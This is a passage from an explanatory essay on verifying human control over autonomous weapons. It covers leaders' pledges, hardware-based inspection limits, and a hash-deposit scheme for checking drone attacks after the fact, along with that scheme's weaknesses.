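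An unwritten promise can still matter if both leaders repeat it to their generals, but this one leaves nearly everything open, since a person who launches a drone for an eight-hour patrol is involved in a military decision. Two years earlier, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this in its account of their meeting. That narrower promise is clearer about which decision people must make, but it would not cover a drone that sinks a ship.

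### Evidence a rival could check

Rules that depend on software are the hardest to verify, because a weapon's owner can change a setting as soon as the inspectors leave. No army wants to show its targeting code to a rival, who would look for ways to fool it.

Inspectors could learn more from a weapon's hardware. They can see how much fuel or battery capacity a drone has, how many missiles it holds and whether it has a radio receiver. A treaty could therefore limit how long armed drones can stay in the air, or require all of them to carry a receiver. Owners could add batteries or ignore the receiver, but modifying thousands of aircraft takes longer than changing a setting and is harder to hide.

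Checking could also take place after an attack. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a method in 2013 that works roughly like this:

1. For every attack, the army records the sensor pictures, the operator's identity and the order to fire.
2. A program computes a hash from this record, which is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file.
3. The army promptly gives the hash, but not the record, to a neutral body.
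4. If another state later claims that a machine attacked without a human decision, investigators ask for the record and compute its hash again.
5. If the two strings match, nobody has changed the record since the army deposited the hash.

This method lets the army keep its secrets unless somebody makes an accusation. It could use the records that the Senate committee wants weapons to keep. It would have helped with one of Kennedy's problems in October 1962, because he could have ruled out the possibility that the Soviets had invented a record days later to excuse the loss of the U-2.

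Depositing a record cannot show that the record was honest in the first place. An army could pay someone to press a button each time the software recommends an attack, and the record would then truthfully show a person approving every shot. An investigation takes days or weeks, while leaders in a crisis may have only hours. A drone with no link to its operators cannot deposit anything until somebody recovers it.
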